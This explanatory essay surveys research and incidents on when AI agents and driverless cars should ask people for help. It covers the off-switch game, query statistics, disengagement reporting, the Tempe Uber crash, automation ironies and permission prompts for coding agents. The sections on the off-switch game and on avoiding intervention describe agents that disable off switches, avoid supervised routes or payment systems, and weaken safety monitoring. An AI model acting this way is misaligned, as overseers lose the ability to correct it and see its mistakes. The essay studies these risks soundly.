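*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) bases caution on doubt about how the world works instead of on similarity. Its agent has a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gathers observations. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of the total probability, such as 95%, and chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

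The agent decides whether to ask the mentor for help by drawing one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculating how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent also asks for help when every plan has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking for help approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event in advance.

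The proof depends on models in which the world ends badly. For any event *E* below a certain level of computational complexity, the list includes a model that matches the real world until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, no observation can tell this model from the truth, so a pessimistic agent keeps it in mind and avoids *E* or asks the mentor. If the model starts with probability *w*, the chance that the agent causes *E* for the first time is at most

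(1 − β) / w

With *w* = 0.001 and β = 99.999%, this is 1%.

The agent therefore stays cautious even when it rarely asks for help. But this protection ends once *E* has happened, even if the mentor caused it. For example, after the mentor has driven into the oncoming lane once, doing so is no longer unprecedented, though doing so in fog still might be.

The list must also include the true model of the world, and the calculations are practical only for very simple lists. The results are about the long run and don't establish when the agent can safely ask less. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a similar long-run result for another agent with a mentor.

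### The off-switch game

An agent may also be uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave a robot three choices. It can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximize *U*, but it does not know what *U* is. Its incentive to wait is

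Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here *E* stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead.

Suppose a helpful action scores 10 and a harmful one scores −50. The table gives the robot's expected score, assuming the person stops every harmful action.

| Robot's probability that the action is harmful | Acts directly | Waits, person allows every helpful action | Waits, person wrongly stops 10% of helpful actions |
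|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot never loses by waiting for a person who never makes mistakes, but the benefit shrinks from 5 to 0.5 to 0 as the robot becomes more certain. If the person does make mistakes, a robot that is 99% certain scores better by bypassing the person. This game has no penalty for waiting. With a penalty of 1, the robot in the second row would bypass even a perfect person.

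If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *m* and variance σ², the incentive is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |m| · Pr(C)

The first term is the benefit of the person's judgement, which depends on the robot's uncertainty, σ², and on π′, which measures how strongly approval depends on *U*. As σ² shrinks, the robot has less reason to wait for the person. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled its best guess at random, where Pr(C) is the probability of being overruled.

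A system is sometimes right to stop deferring to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain also stops deferring, and they conclude that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct".

Later work supports the link between uncertainty and deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that deference depends on where the robot can get information. If the robot has another way to learn what people want, it may do better to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

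The robot in this game defers to the person because their judgement is useful information, so its deference does not protect an authority's right to stop the robot once it has become confident.

### Losing feedback

A system can discover that it asks for help too often, because the answers keep matching what it would have done anyway. But if it stops asking too early, it no longer gets the answers that would correct it. In the overtaking task, the simulated car stopped receiving feedback once it began to pass unsupervised. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a related problem in which a learner gets feedback after only one of its two answers, just as a taster learns only about the apples they eat.

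The theorems of Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy never changes, so old answers remain valid. In practice, that policy may need to change. Suppose a car has learned to overtake parked trucks on a road, and the road authority then raises the speed limit. Oncoming vehicles now arrive sooner, but the view from behind a truck is the same. The car doesn't ask for help because its memory contains many similar situations, even though the advice stored with them is out of date.

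The system can also change. A camera may slip out of alignment, or an update may alter how the car accelerates. Cohen and Hutter allow for a changing world, but only if the agent's list already includes a model of the change.

Random questions can reveal such changes because they do not depend on whether the situation looks familiar. If a system asks about a share *q* of its actions, and the person catches every error among them, the average number of errors that get through before the first catch is

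(1 − q) / q

At a query rate of 10%, an average of nine errors get through before a person catches one. At 1%, the average is 99, and at zero nobody catches any. A lower error rate delays the first catch but does not reduce these averages. With one error per 1,000 actions and a query rate of 1%, the first catch comes after 100,000 actions on average.

A crash also provides feedback, but asking for help was meant to prevent crashes. Near misses can give an earlier warning if the system can recognise them.

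### Six thousand supervised trials

In the earlier example, where a question costs 5 and a failure loses 10,000, acting alone pays only if the probability of failure is below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Suppose a person supervises *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Being 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.05% therefore requires about 6,000 trials without a failure. At the same confidence level, ten successes, as in the earlier example, would rule out only failure probabilities above 26%.

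At 5 per question, 6,000 trials cost 30,000, as much as three failures. Cheaper questions do not reduce this total, because the system needs proportionally more of them. The threshold is *c*/*L*, where *c* is now the cost of a question and *L* the loss from a failure, so the evidence takes 3*L*/*c* questions and costs 3*L*. If a question cost 1 instead of 5, the system would need 30,000 trials, which would still cost 30,000.

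A good system can also fail the test. If its true probability of failure is 0.01%, five times better than required, it still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 6,000 trials. After one failure, reaching the same confidence takes about 9,500 trials in total.

A planner that minimizes expected cost would stop asking sooner. If it starts by treating every probability of failure as equally likely, its average estimate after *n* clean trials is 1/(n + 2), which falls to the 0.05% threshold after about 2,000 trials. At that point, the true probability still has a 37% chance of being above the threshold. Gated exploration can require even less evidence, since one yes from the driver is enough to allow a new level of autonomy.

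For rare actions, collecting 6,000 trials may take longer than anyone will use the system:

| How often the action comes up | Time to reach 6,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Once a month | 500 years |
| Once a day | 16 years |
| 20 times a day | 300 days |
| 1,000 times a day across a fleet | 6 days |

A fleet helps only if its vehicles run the same software and the trials cover the conditions in question. Six thousand passes on clear mornings provide little evidence about how the vehicles perform in fog. If 1% of passes happen in fog, the fleet needs 600,000 passes to collect 6,000 foggy ones.

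An update can restart the count of supervised actions if it could change the agent's probability of failure. If an agent needs 6,000 supervised actions before it can act alone, it needs 60 days of supervision at 100 actions a day. If its developer releases such an update every 30 days, the agent never completes its supervision. At 400 actions a day, it would finish in 15 days and could act alone for the other half of each cycle. Developers can keep earlier evidence if they can show that an update does not affect the action. They can also replay recorded cases, though these include only situations the system has already met.

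The number of clean trials needed grows in proportion to the possible loss. If a failure would lose 1 million, the system needs 600,000 clean trials, and if nobody can put a limit on the loss, no number is enough. With the original figures, an agent that takes ten irreversible actions a year would need 600 years of supervised trials to justify acting alone, while continuing to ask costs 50 a year.

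## What goes wrong when human involvement is a cost?

If the agent in the last example keeps asking, the cost is 50 a year, which counts only the person's time. The calculation compares that time with the failures the person prevents and omits any other benefit of involving them. A planner can therefore minimize its costs correctly and still involve people too little.

### Benefits missing from the calculation

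The ask-or-act rule compares the cost of a question, *c*, with the loss the answer is expected to prevent, p · L · r. A fuller rule would add a term *v* for the question's other benefits, so that the system asks when

p · L · r + v > c

With the earlier figures, where a question costs 5 and a failure loses 10,000, the system should ask when the chance of failure is above 0.05%. A *v* of 3 lowers that threshold to 0.02%. If *v* is more than 5, the system should ask even when it cannot fail.

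One such benefit is accountability, because an approval leaves a record of who made the decision. Another is training data. The simulated car from earlier stopped receiving feedback once it began to overtake unsupervised, and its costs did not include that loss. When an agent asks before acting, people also get a chance to change their minds. For example, someone who told an agent to delete old customer files might see the list and remember that one of the customers is suing the company. The agent may be certain that it can delete the files correctly, so its estimate of failure would not lead it to ask.

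Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, studied agents whose instructions left out something important. They prepared 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory, and rewrote each one so that the goal, the context or the restrictions were missing or ambiguous. They then ran five language models on every version. These are the results for three of the versions:

| What the instructions left out | Completed the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both |
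|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

Agents that hadn't been told the restrictions completed as many tasks as agents that had, but broke the restrictions almost every time. A designer who scored agents only on completed tasks would see no value in their asking what they were allowed to do. The uninformed agents weren't disobeying, but asking could have revealed the restrictions before they broke them.

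Designers can add *v* to the calculation when the benefit is training data, because they can estimate how much an answer will improve later decisions. The value of accountability is harder to estimate, since the person who needs the record may be the victim of a future accident. Leaving out such benefits is a fault of particular cost functions, not of costs in general, but it is an easy mistake when staff time appears in a budget and the benefits don't.

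### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

Agents may ask too few questions even if nobody penalizes them for asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) adds three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions to each of 300 programming and database tasks. A simulated colleague resolves any of these if the agent asks about it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had complete information, but 39% when it had to work out what to ask. On the programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 67% to 2%, and no model asked about more than 36% of the problems. Trinh and colleagues had selected tasks that agents almost never solved without help, so these figures measure how agents perform when they need to ask, not how often they need to ask in ordinary work.

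The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's models usually didn't notice that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of one group of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

Huang and colleagues found in October 2026 that newer, stronger models also rarely asked for clarification. They ran each model in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its input. When instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. Developers can apparently change how often a model asks without retraining it.

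Agents were especially unlikely to ask about restrictions. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received complete instructions, the share of fully successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing.

### How training rewards change the number of questions

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) compared four ways of rewarding a small language model that answered questions about financial tables. Some of the questions were ambiguous, for instance because the table covered two years and the user had not named one. All four methods rewarded correct answers. Some also rewarded asking something informative, asking at the right time, or both.

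The model earned a timing bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and lost 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear query. The last column below applies each version's rates to 1,000 queries, of which 160 are ambiguous, the same proportion as in the dataset.

| Reward in addition to correct answers | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear | Queries with a question, per 1,000 |
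|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 43 |
| Informative questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 58 |
| Timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 262 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 358 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers missed more than nine out of ten ambiguous queries. With both rewards, it caught most of them and its answers improved, but it asked for clarification on about eight times as many queries. Of those 358 queries, 218 were already clear, so about three-fifths of the interruptions were unnecessary.

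Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model with 0.3 for each question that identified a real problem and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On these figures alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model also received a final reward based on the share of problems it found. After training, it asked more relevant questions, found more of the problems and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

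In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) deducted 2 points when their model answered too early, but only 0.8 when it asked a question that missed the point. So before the last turn, even a useless question scored better than an answer. This makes sense when every training query has something missing, but in ordinary use a model trained this way might ask about everything.

### Avoiding places where people intervene

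A system can also reduce the cost of human involvement by avoiding people who would intervene, as the simulated car in Amherst did when it changed its routes. Basich and colleagues' planner can lower the expected cost of overrides by driving in a way that needs fewer of them, or by going where people are less likely to override it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes the same problem in a robot that learns by trial and error. The robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it inside. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets for working outdoors, so it may learn to stay indoors even when the weather is dry.

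"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that some learning methods do not become biased against tasks that people interrupt. Q-learning, for example, values an action as if the robot will take the best available action next, so interrupting the robot outdoors does not make outdoor work look worse. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so it needs a modification to avoid the bias. Neither result helps with a planner designed to count interruptions as a cost.

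In defence of such a planner, people often intervene because a place is dangerous, and a cautious learner driver might avoid downtown Amherst too.

An agent that minimizes human involvement does harm when it avoids a system only because people supervise it. Suppose a company reviews payments made through one system but not through another. The agent will prefer the second system, even if mistakes are just as common there. The reviewers will then see fewer mistakes, and the company may conclude that the agent has improved.

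To tell the two cases apart, designers could run the planner again with the cost of the person's time set to zero. If the detour disappears, then according to the planner's own model, it was avoiding supervision. But the model may leave out a hazard, such as black ice that the sensors can't detect. If the driver intervenes because of that ice, the detour will disappear in the test even though it was keeping the car safe.

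For software agents, a simpler remedy is to select actions for review at random, after the agent has committed to them and at the same rate everywhere. The agent then cannot reduce its chance of review by choosing a different route or payment system.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. It had no satisfying explanation, and the cases do not show that a cost on oversight caused this behavior.

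### Who sets the price of attention?

The company that pays the reviewers usually decides how much their time should count. Suppose a failure causes a total loss of 10,000, but the company bears only 2,500 of it. If asking a reviewer costs the company 5, asking saves it money only when the probability of failure is above 0.2%. Counting everyone's losses, it should start asking at 0.05%. Between these two probabilities, the company saves money by not asking, but other people lose more on average than it saves.

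Remote assistance for driverless cars involves many such choices. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, summarizes seven companies' answers to the senator's questions. Average one-way delays between cars and remote staff ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. No federal standard limits these delays, so each company in effect decides how much delay is safe.

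Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, where the delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for its US staff. These overseas assistants need a local driving licence but not a US one. Other road users bear part of the risk and had no say in these arrangements. But the report does not establish that the arrangements caused a crash, and a short delay matters less when a car is stationary and waiting for advice.

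Software that learns from impatient users can also treat other users as if they were impatient. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask users about details missing from their description of an image. One version learned from simulated users who answered every question, and another from users who could stop answering at any point.

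The researchers then let each version decide when to stop, with users willing to answer every question. On average, the version trained on patient users asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were missing details, and the version trained on impatient users asked 4.8 fewer. By stopping early, they missed information that the users would have provided. Even with impatient users, the version trained on patient users recovered slightly more details.

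Economists would probably reply that the company should pay for all the harm it causes. If it bore the full 10,000, its threshold would be 0.05%, and nobody would need to tell it when to ask a human. This works only if victims can prove what happened and the company can afford to pay. Proof may depend on records of human decisions, a benefit of human involvement that the company left out of its calculation.

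Someone who both answers an agent's questions and bears the losses from its mistakes can reasonably decide how to weigh one against the other. For instance, someone who uses an agent to organize their own photographs can decide how many interruptions they would accept to avoid losing one. But the agent's developer doesn't spend time answering the questions, and the user's approval may shift the blame for a mistake to the user. The developer could therefore have a reason to make the agent ask too often.

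### When the number of interventions becomes a target

A company that wants to reduce human involvement needs to measure it, and the easiest measure is the number of interventions. Once people are under pressure to lower that number, it becomes a less reliable guide to safety, an effect that economists call Goodhart's law.

#### California's disengagement reports

California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements. These were occasions when the technology failed and switched off, or the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists often used the reports to rank companies by how far their cars drove between disengagements.

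A company could improve its ranking by choosing easier roads. Suppose its cars disengage once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles in the suburbs. If they drive half their miles in each, they average about 1,900 miles between disengagements. If they drive only a tenth of their miles downtown, the average rises to about 6,900 with the same software. A company could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would improve the figure but make testing more dangerous.

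Kyle Vogt, a founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that disengagement figures didn't show whether a car was ready for commercial service. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles*. But the reports left out much of the driving that mattered most to the public, because companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under the deployment permits they need to offer a commercial service.

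The department proposed replacing the reports with other measures, and announced new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new reporting focuses on system failures, hard braking and immobilized cars, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The rules also set licensing and training requirements for remote staff.

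These measures are closer to what other road users experience, but companies could start treating them as targets too. A company could reduce hard braking by making its cars slower to brake, and a 2018 crash shows why that is dangerous.

#### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Wakabayashi reported that month in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* that Uber's cars in Arizona had been struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention.

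The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The car recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but its software then delayed its response for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent the car from reacting to false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at a phone. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the autumn before the crash and rarely checked how its operators behaved.

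The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It did not blame the intervention target. But the crash shows a weakness in counting interventions, because an operator who isn't watching the road doesn't intervene, which makes the car look more capable.

#### What a request for remote help means

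Cars without anyone on board may still need remote help, and the figures on how often are open to interpretation. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt, by then the company's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance for 2 to 4% of the time. Cruise also told CNBC that its cars requested help every four to five miles.

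A car that needs help every four to five miles can also be one that needs help 2 to 4% of the time. At an average of 10 miles per hour, it takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover that distance, and 2 to 4% of that time is roughly 30 to 70 seconds. The distance figure makes the car sound much more dependent on help than the time figure does.

Vogt also said that cars often requested help before they were certain they needed it, and that many solved the problem before anyone looked. If Cruise had been under pressure to reduce requests, these early ones would have been the easiest to remove, even though they gave staff the most time to respond. Vogt saw little benefit in reducing assistance much further, partly because human review was useful.

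Outsiders still can't make this comparison for other companies, because all seven companies in the senator's investigation withheld how often their staff help. Waymo's staffing figures don't rule out a rate similar to Cruise's. Its 70 or so agents served cars that drove more than four million miles a week. Even if those cars requested help as often as Cruise's had, the agents could handle every request as long as each took no more than 42 to 53 seconds.

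The senator's office treats the frequency of assistance as evidence of how autonomous a car is. Publishing that number would help the public judge the companies' claims, but it would also give each company a reason to lower the number. The number also wouldn't show what kind of help staff provide. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's staff give advice but don't drive, according to *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Some can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo had used this function only in training.

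A count of interventions does not distinguish correct help from mistakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

Companies can still use the count to plan staffing or to find places where their cars have trouble. If regulators publish it, they should pair it with measures that get worse when cars request help too rarely or receive bad advice, such as traffic violations and immobilized cars. That would make it harder for a company to improve one figure without worsening another.

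### What a price gets right

A cost on human involvement has a real advantage over leaving the decision to a model's habits, because designers have to state what they think attention is worth. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant with the reward

accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the answer)

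The assistant receives α and β along with the user's query. It should ask a question if doing so would raise its expected accuracy by more than α. A designer can change either number without retraining the model, and the assistant adapted to values not used in training. Someone who thinks it asks too little can therefore argue that α is too high.

How the instructions describe the user can have a similar effect. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks with missing information and varied the description of the user in its instructions. When the user was described as present and waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions, and the answers raised its average score by 25.6 points. When the user was described as a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained 16.7 points.

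The model lost 8.9 points by asking 142 fewer questions, or about 0.06 points per question dropped. The questions it still asked added about 0.13 points each, roughly twice as much, so it had mostly dropped the less useful ones. Whether the loss was acceptable depends on what the missing points represent.

Better questions can also save time with little or no loss in performance. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests a method that weighs the value of each question against the burden of asking it. The method scored 0.57 for correctness with 3.6 clarifications per query, while a competing method scored 0.58 with 6.9. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), training reduced an agent's calls to a program that questions the user from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, and success on airline tasks rose from 13.3%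 to 17.3%.

These results come from simulated users, but M R and colleagues also tested their assistant with 76 people. The version trained on patient users helped people match a reference image more closely than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time.

Fewer requests may also keep reviewers alert, since people who see too many can end up approving all of them. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and catches six of those. Penalizing the system for each request cuts the total to 20, including nine of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer now has time to catch 90% of the dangerous requests they receive, they will catch about eight instead of six. But if the system underestimates the risk of four dangerous requests and sends only the other six, the reviewer will catch about five, fewer than before.

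Too many requests for human help can also delay everyone. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops, but some first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog and added to congestion. It had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and planned to adjust them. A penalty on each request that rose with the length of the queue would have discouraged the least useful requests first, if the cars could identify them.

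## What goes wrong when human involvement is compulsory?

A rule that sets a minimum level of human involvement can ensure that a system consults a person often enough, but the person may still answer badly because they are bored, rushed, out of practice or under pressure to say yes. For example, a driver whose car must wait for approval may give it without looking at the road.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic early account of this problem. Bainbridge wrote about automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, but most of her points also apply to someone supervising a car or a software agent.

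### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. The rest is usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an operator who has only watched the controls for years may be a beginner again. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills. She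 knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

Monitoring requires attention, which fades quickly. According to research Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings at intervals. But people can copy numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" may require even less thought.

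Designers can add alarms, but operators learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, and an alarm detects 99% of these faults but also goes off in 1% of the checks where there is no fault. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, so an operator who dismisses every alarm is right about 99% of the time. Bainbridge also pointed out that somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

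People may also stop checking a machine because they trust it, which is called automation bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to guard against it. Sometimes, though, overseers have no basis other than trust for accepting a machine's decisions. Bainbridge argued that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, then expecting a person to tell which of its decisions to reject is "an impossible task".

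That is too pessimistic for some kinds of review, because checking a decision can be easier than making it. A shop owner who can't code can still see that an agent is about to delete the customer database, provided the deletion is stated in the request.

### Too little time to take over

Operators of manually controlled plants often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that knowledge. Bainbridge therefore matched the role of the person to the speed of the failure:

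| Situation | Who should respond |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | The machine shuts itself down |
| The process can wait several minutes | A person works out what is happening and then acts |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | A person uses responses practised on a realistic simulator |
| Harm follows within seconds, without warning | The machine responds, and if it can't do so reliably, nobody should build it unless the cost of failure is acceptable |

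A car stuck behind a parked truck can usually wait several minutes, so asking the driver for approval is reasonable. But the Uber car in Tempe detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 21 metres in that time. An operator could help only by watching the road throughout the trip, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

Automatic controls can also use up the time a person needs to respond. They may correct for a growing fault and so mask it until they no longer can, which leaves the person to take control late and in the worst conditions. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, even though engineers often consider gradual failure a virtue.

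### Professionals with a biased adviser

A person with plenty of time may still fail to correct a machine. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2023 (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train programs that predicted who would do well. A "generic" program used gender and nationality, which a "fair" program left out. The generic program strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

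Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Of these professionals, 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from a fair program and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

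Despite the warning, these professionals followed the generic program as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who received no advice tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair program showed no such tendency, and those advised by the generic program tended to favour men.

However, these professionals often rejected the program's suggestions. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore found "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on a program, rather than automation bias.

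The two findings are compatible because a small influence adds up when it always favours the same side. An overseer who picks the program's favourite in 55 of 100 pairs looks independent, but over 1,000 pairs the favourites win 100 more times than the others. Regulators therefore shouldn't take frequent overrides as proof that people are correcting a program's mistakes. The overseers may be replacing its biases with their own, as some did when they overrode the fair program.

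The stakes in this experiment were a few euros, and nobody lost a real job or loan. A bank employee who has to justify each decision might be more careful, or might find it easier to defend a decision the computer recommended.

### Clicking through permission prompts

Software agents provide the most detailed recent evidence on compulsory approval. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area that usually covers only the current project and has no internet access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval. The user can then approve the action once or, as OpenAI explains elsewhere, all actions of that type for the rest of the session.

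The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99.9% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. To find out whether users are checking, researchers need to know how users respond to a command they should refuse.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 people paid to use Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had been changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

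Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, but the drop may also occur because people who click quickly without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. And Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

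The pattern was the same in real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are harder to compare because users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

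Prompts also fail when they don't explain what the person is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had allowed actions without a prompt. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt may display the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file, so even a careful user can't judge it without opening the file.

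#### When dangerous requests are common

People do better when more of the requests are bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another left the decision to a program, and the third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

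The group that wrote rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Yan's figures imply that it stopped about 40% of them, compared with about 54% for the program and 60% for the people who reviewed every action. That 60% is more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's study. The two studies differed in their tasks, their participants and how often bad requests appeared. In Yan's study, bad requests made up more than a third of all actions, so people had good reason to expect another one soon.

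Writing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people didn't review the remaining ones more carefully. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. Fatigue can't fully explain the poor reviews, since only the group that relied on a program had fewer prompts to answer.

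#### From approving to interrupting

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

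Anthropic interprets this as a change from approval to active supervision. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures don't show which problems people missed, or whether they interrupted in time, for example before a deletion was complete.

Others turn off prompts just to stop seeing them. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. A strict minimum of human involvement can therefore reduce oversight if users can turn it off.

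#### What developers use instead

OpenAI has its own counterpart to Anthropic's auto mode, called Auto-review, in which a second program reviews only the actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give figures for a typical set of 10,000 actions:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
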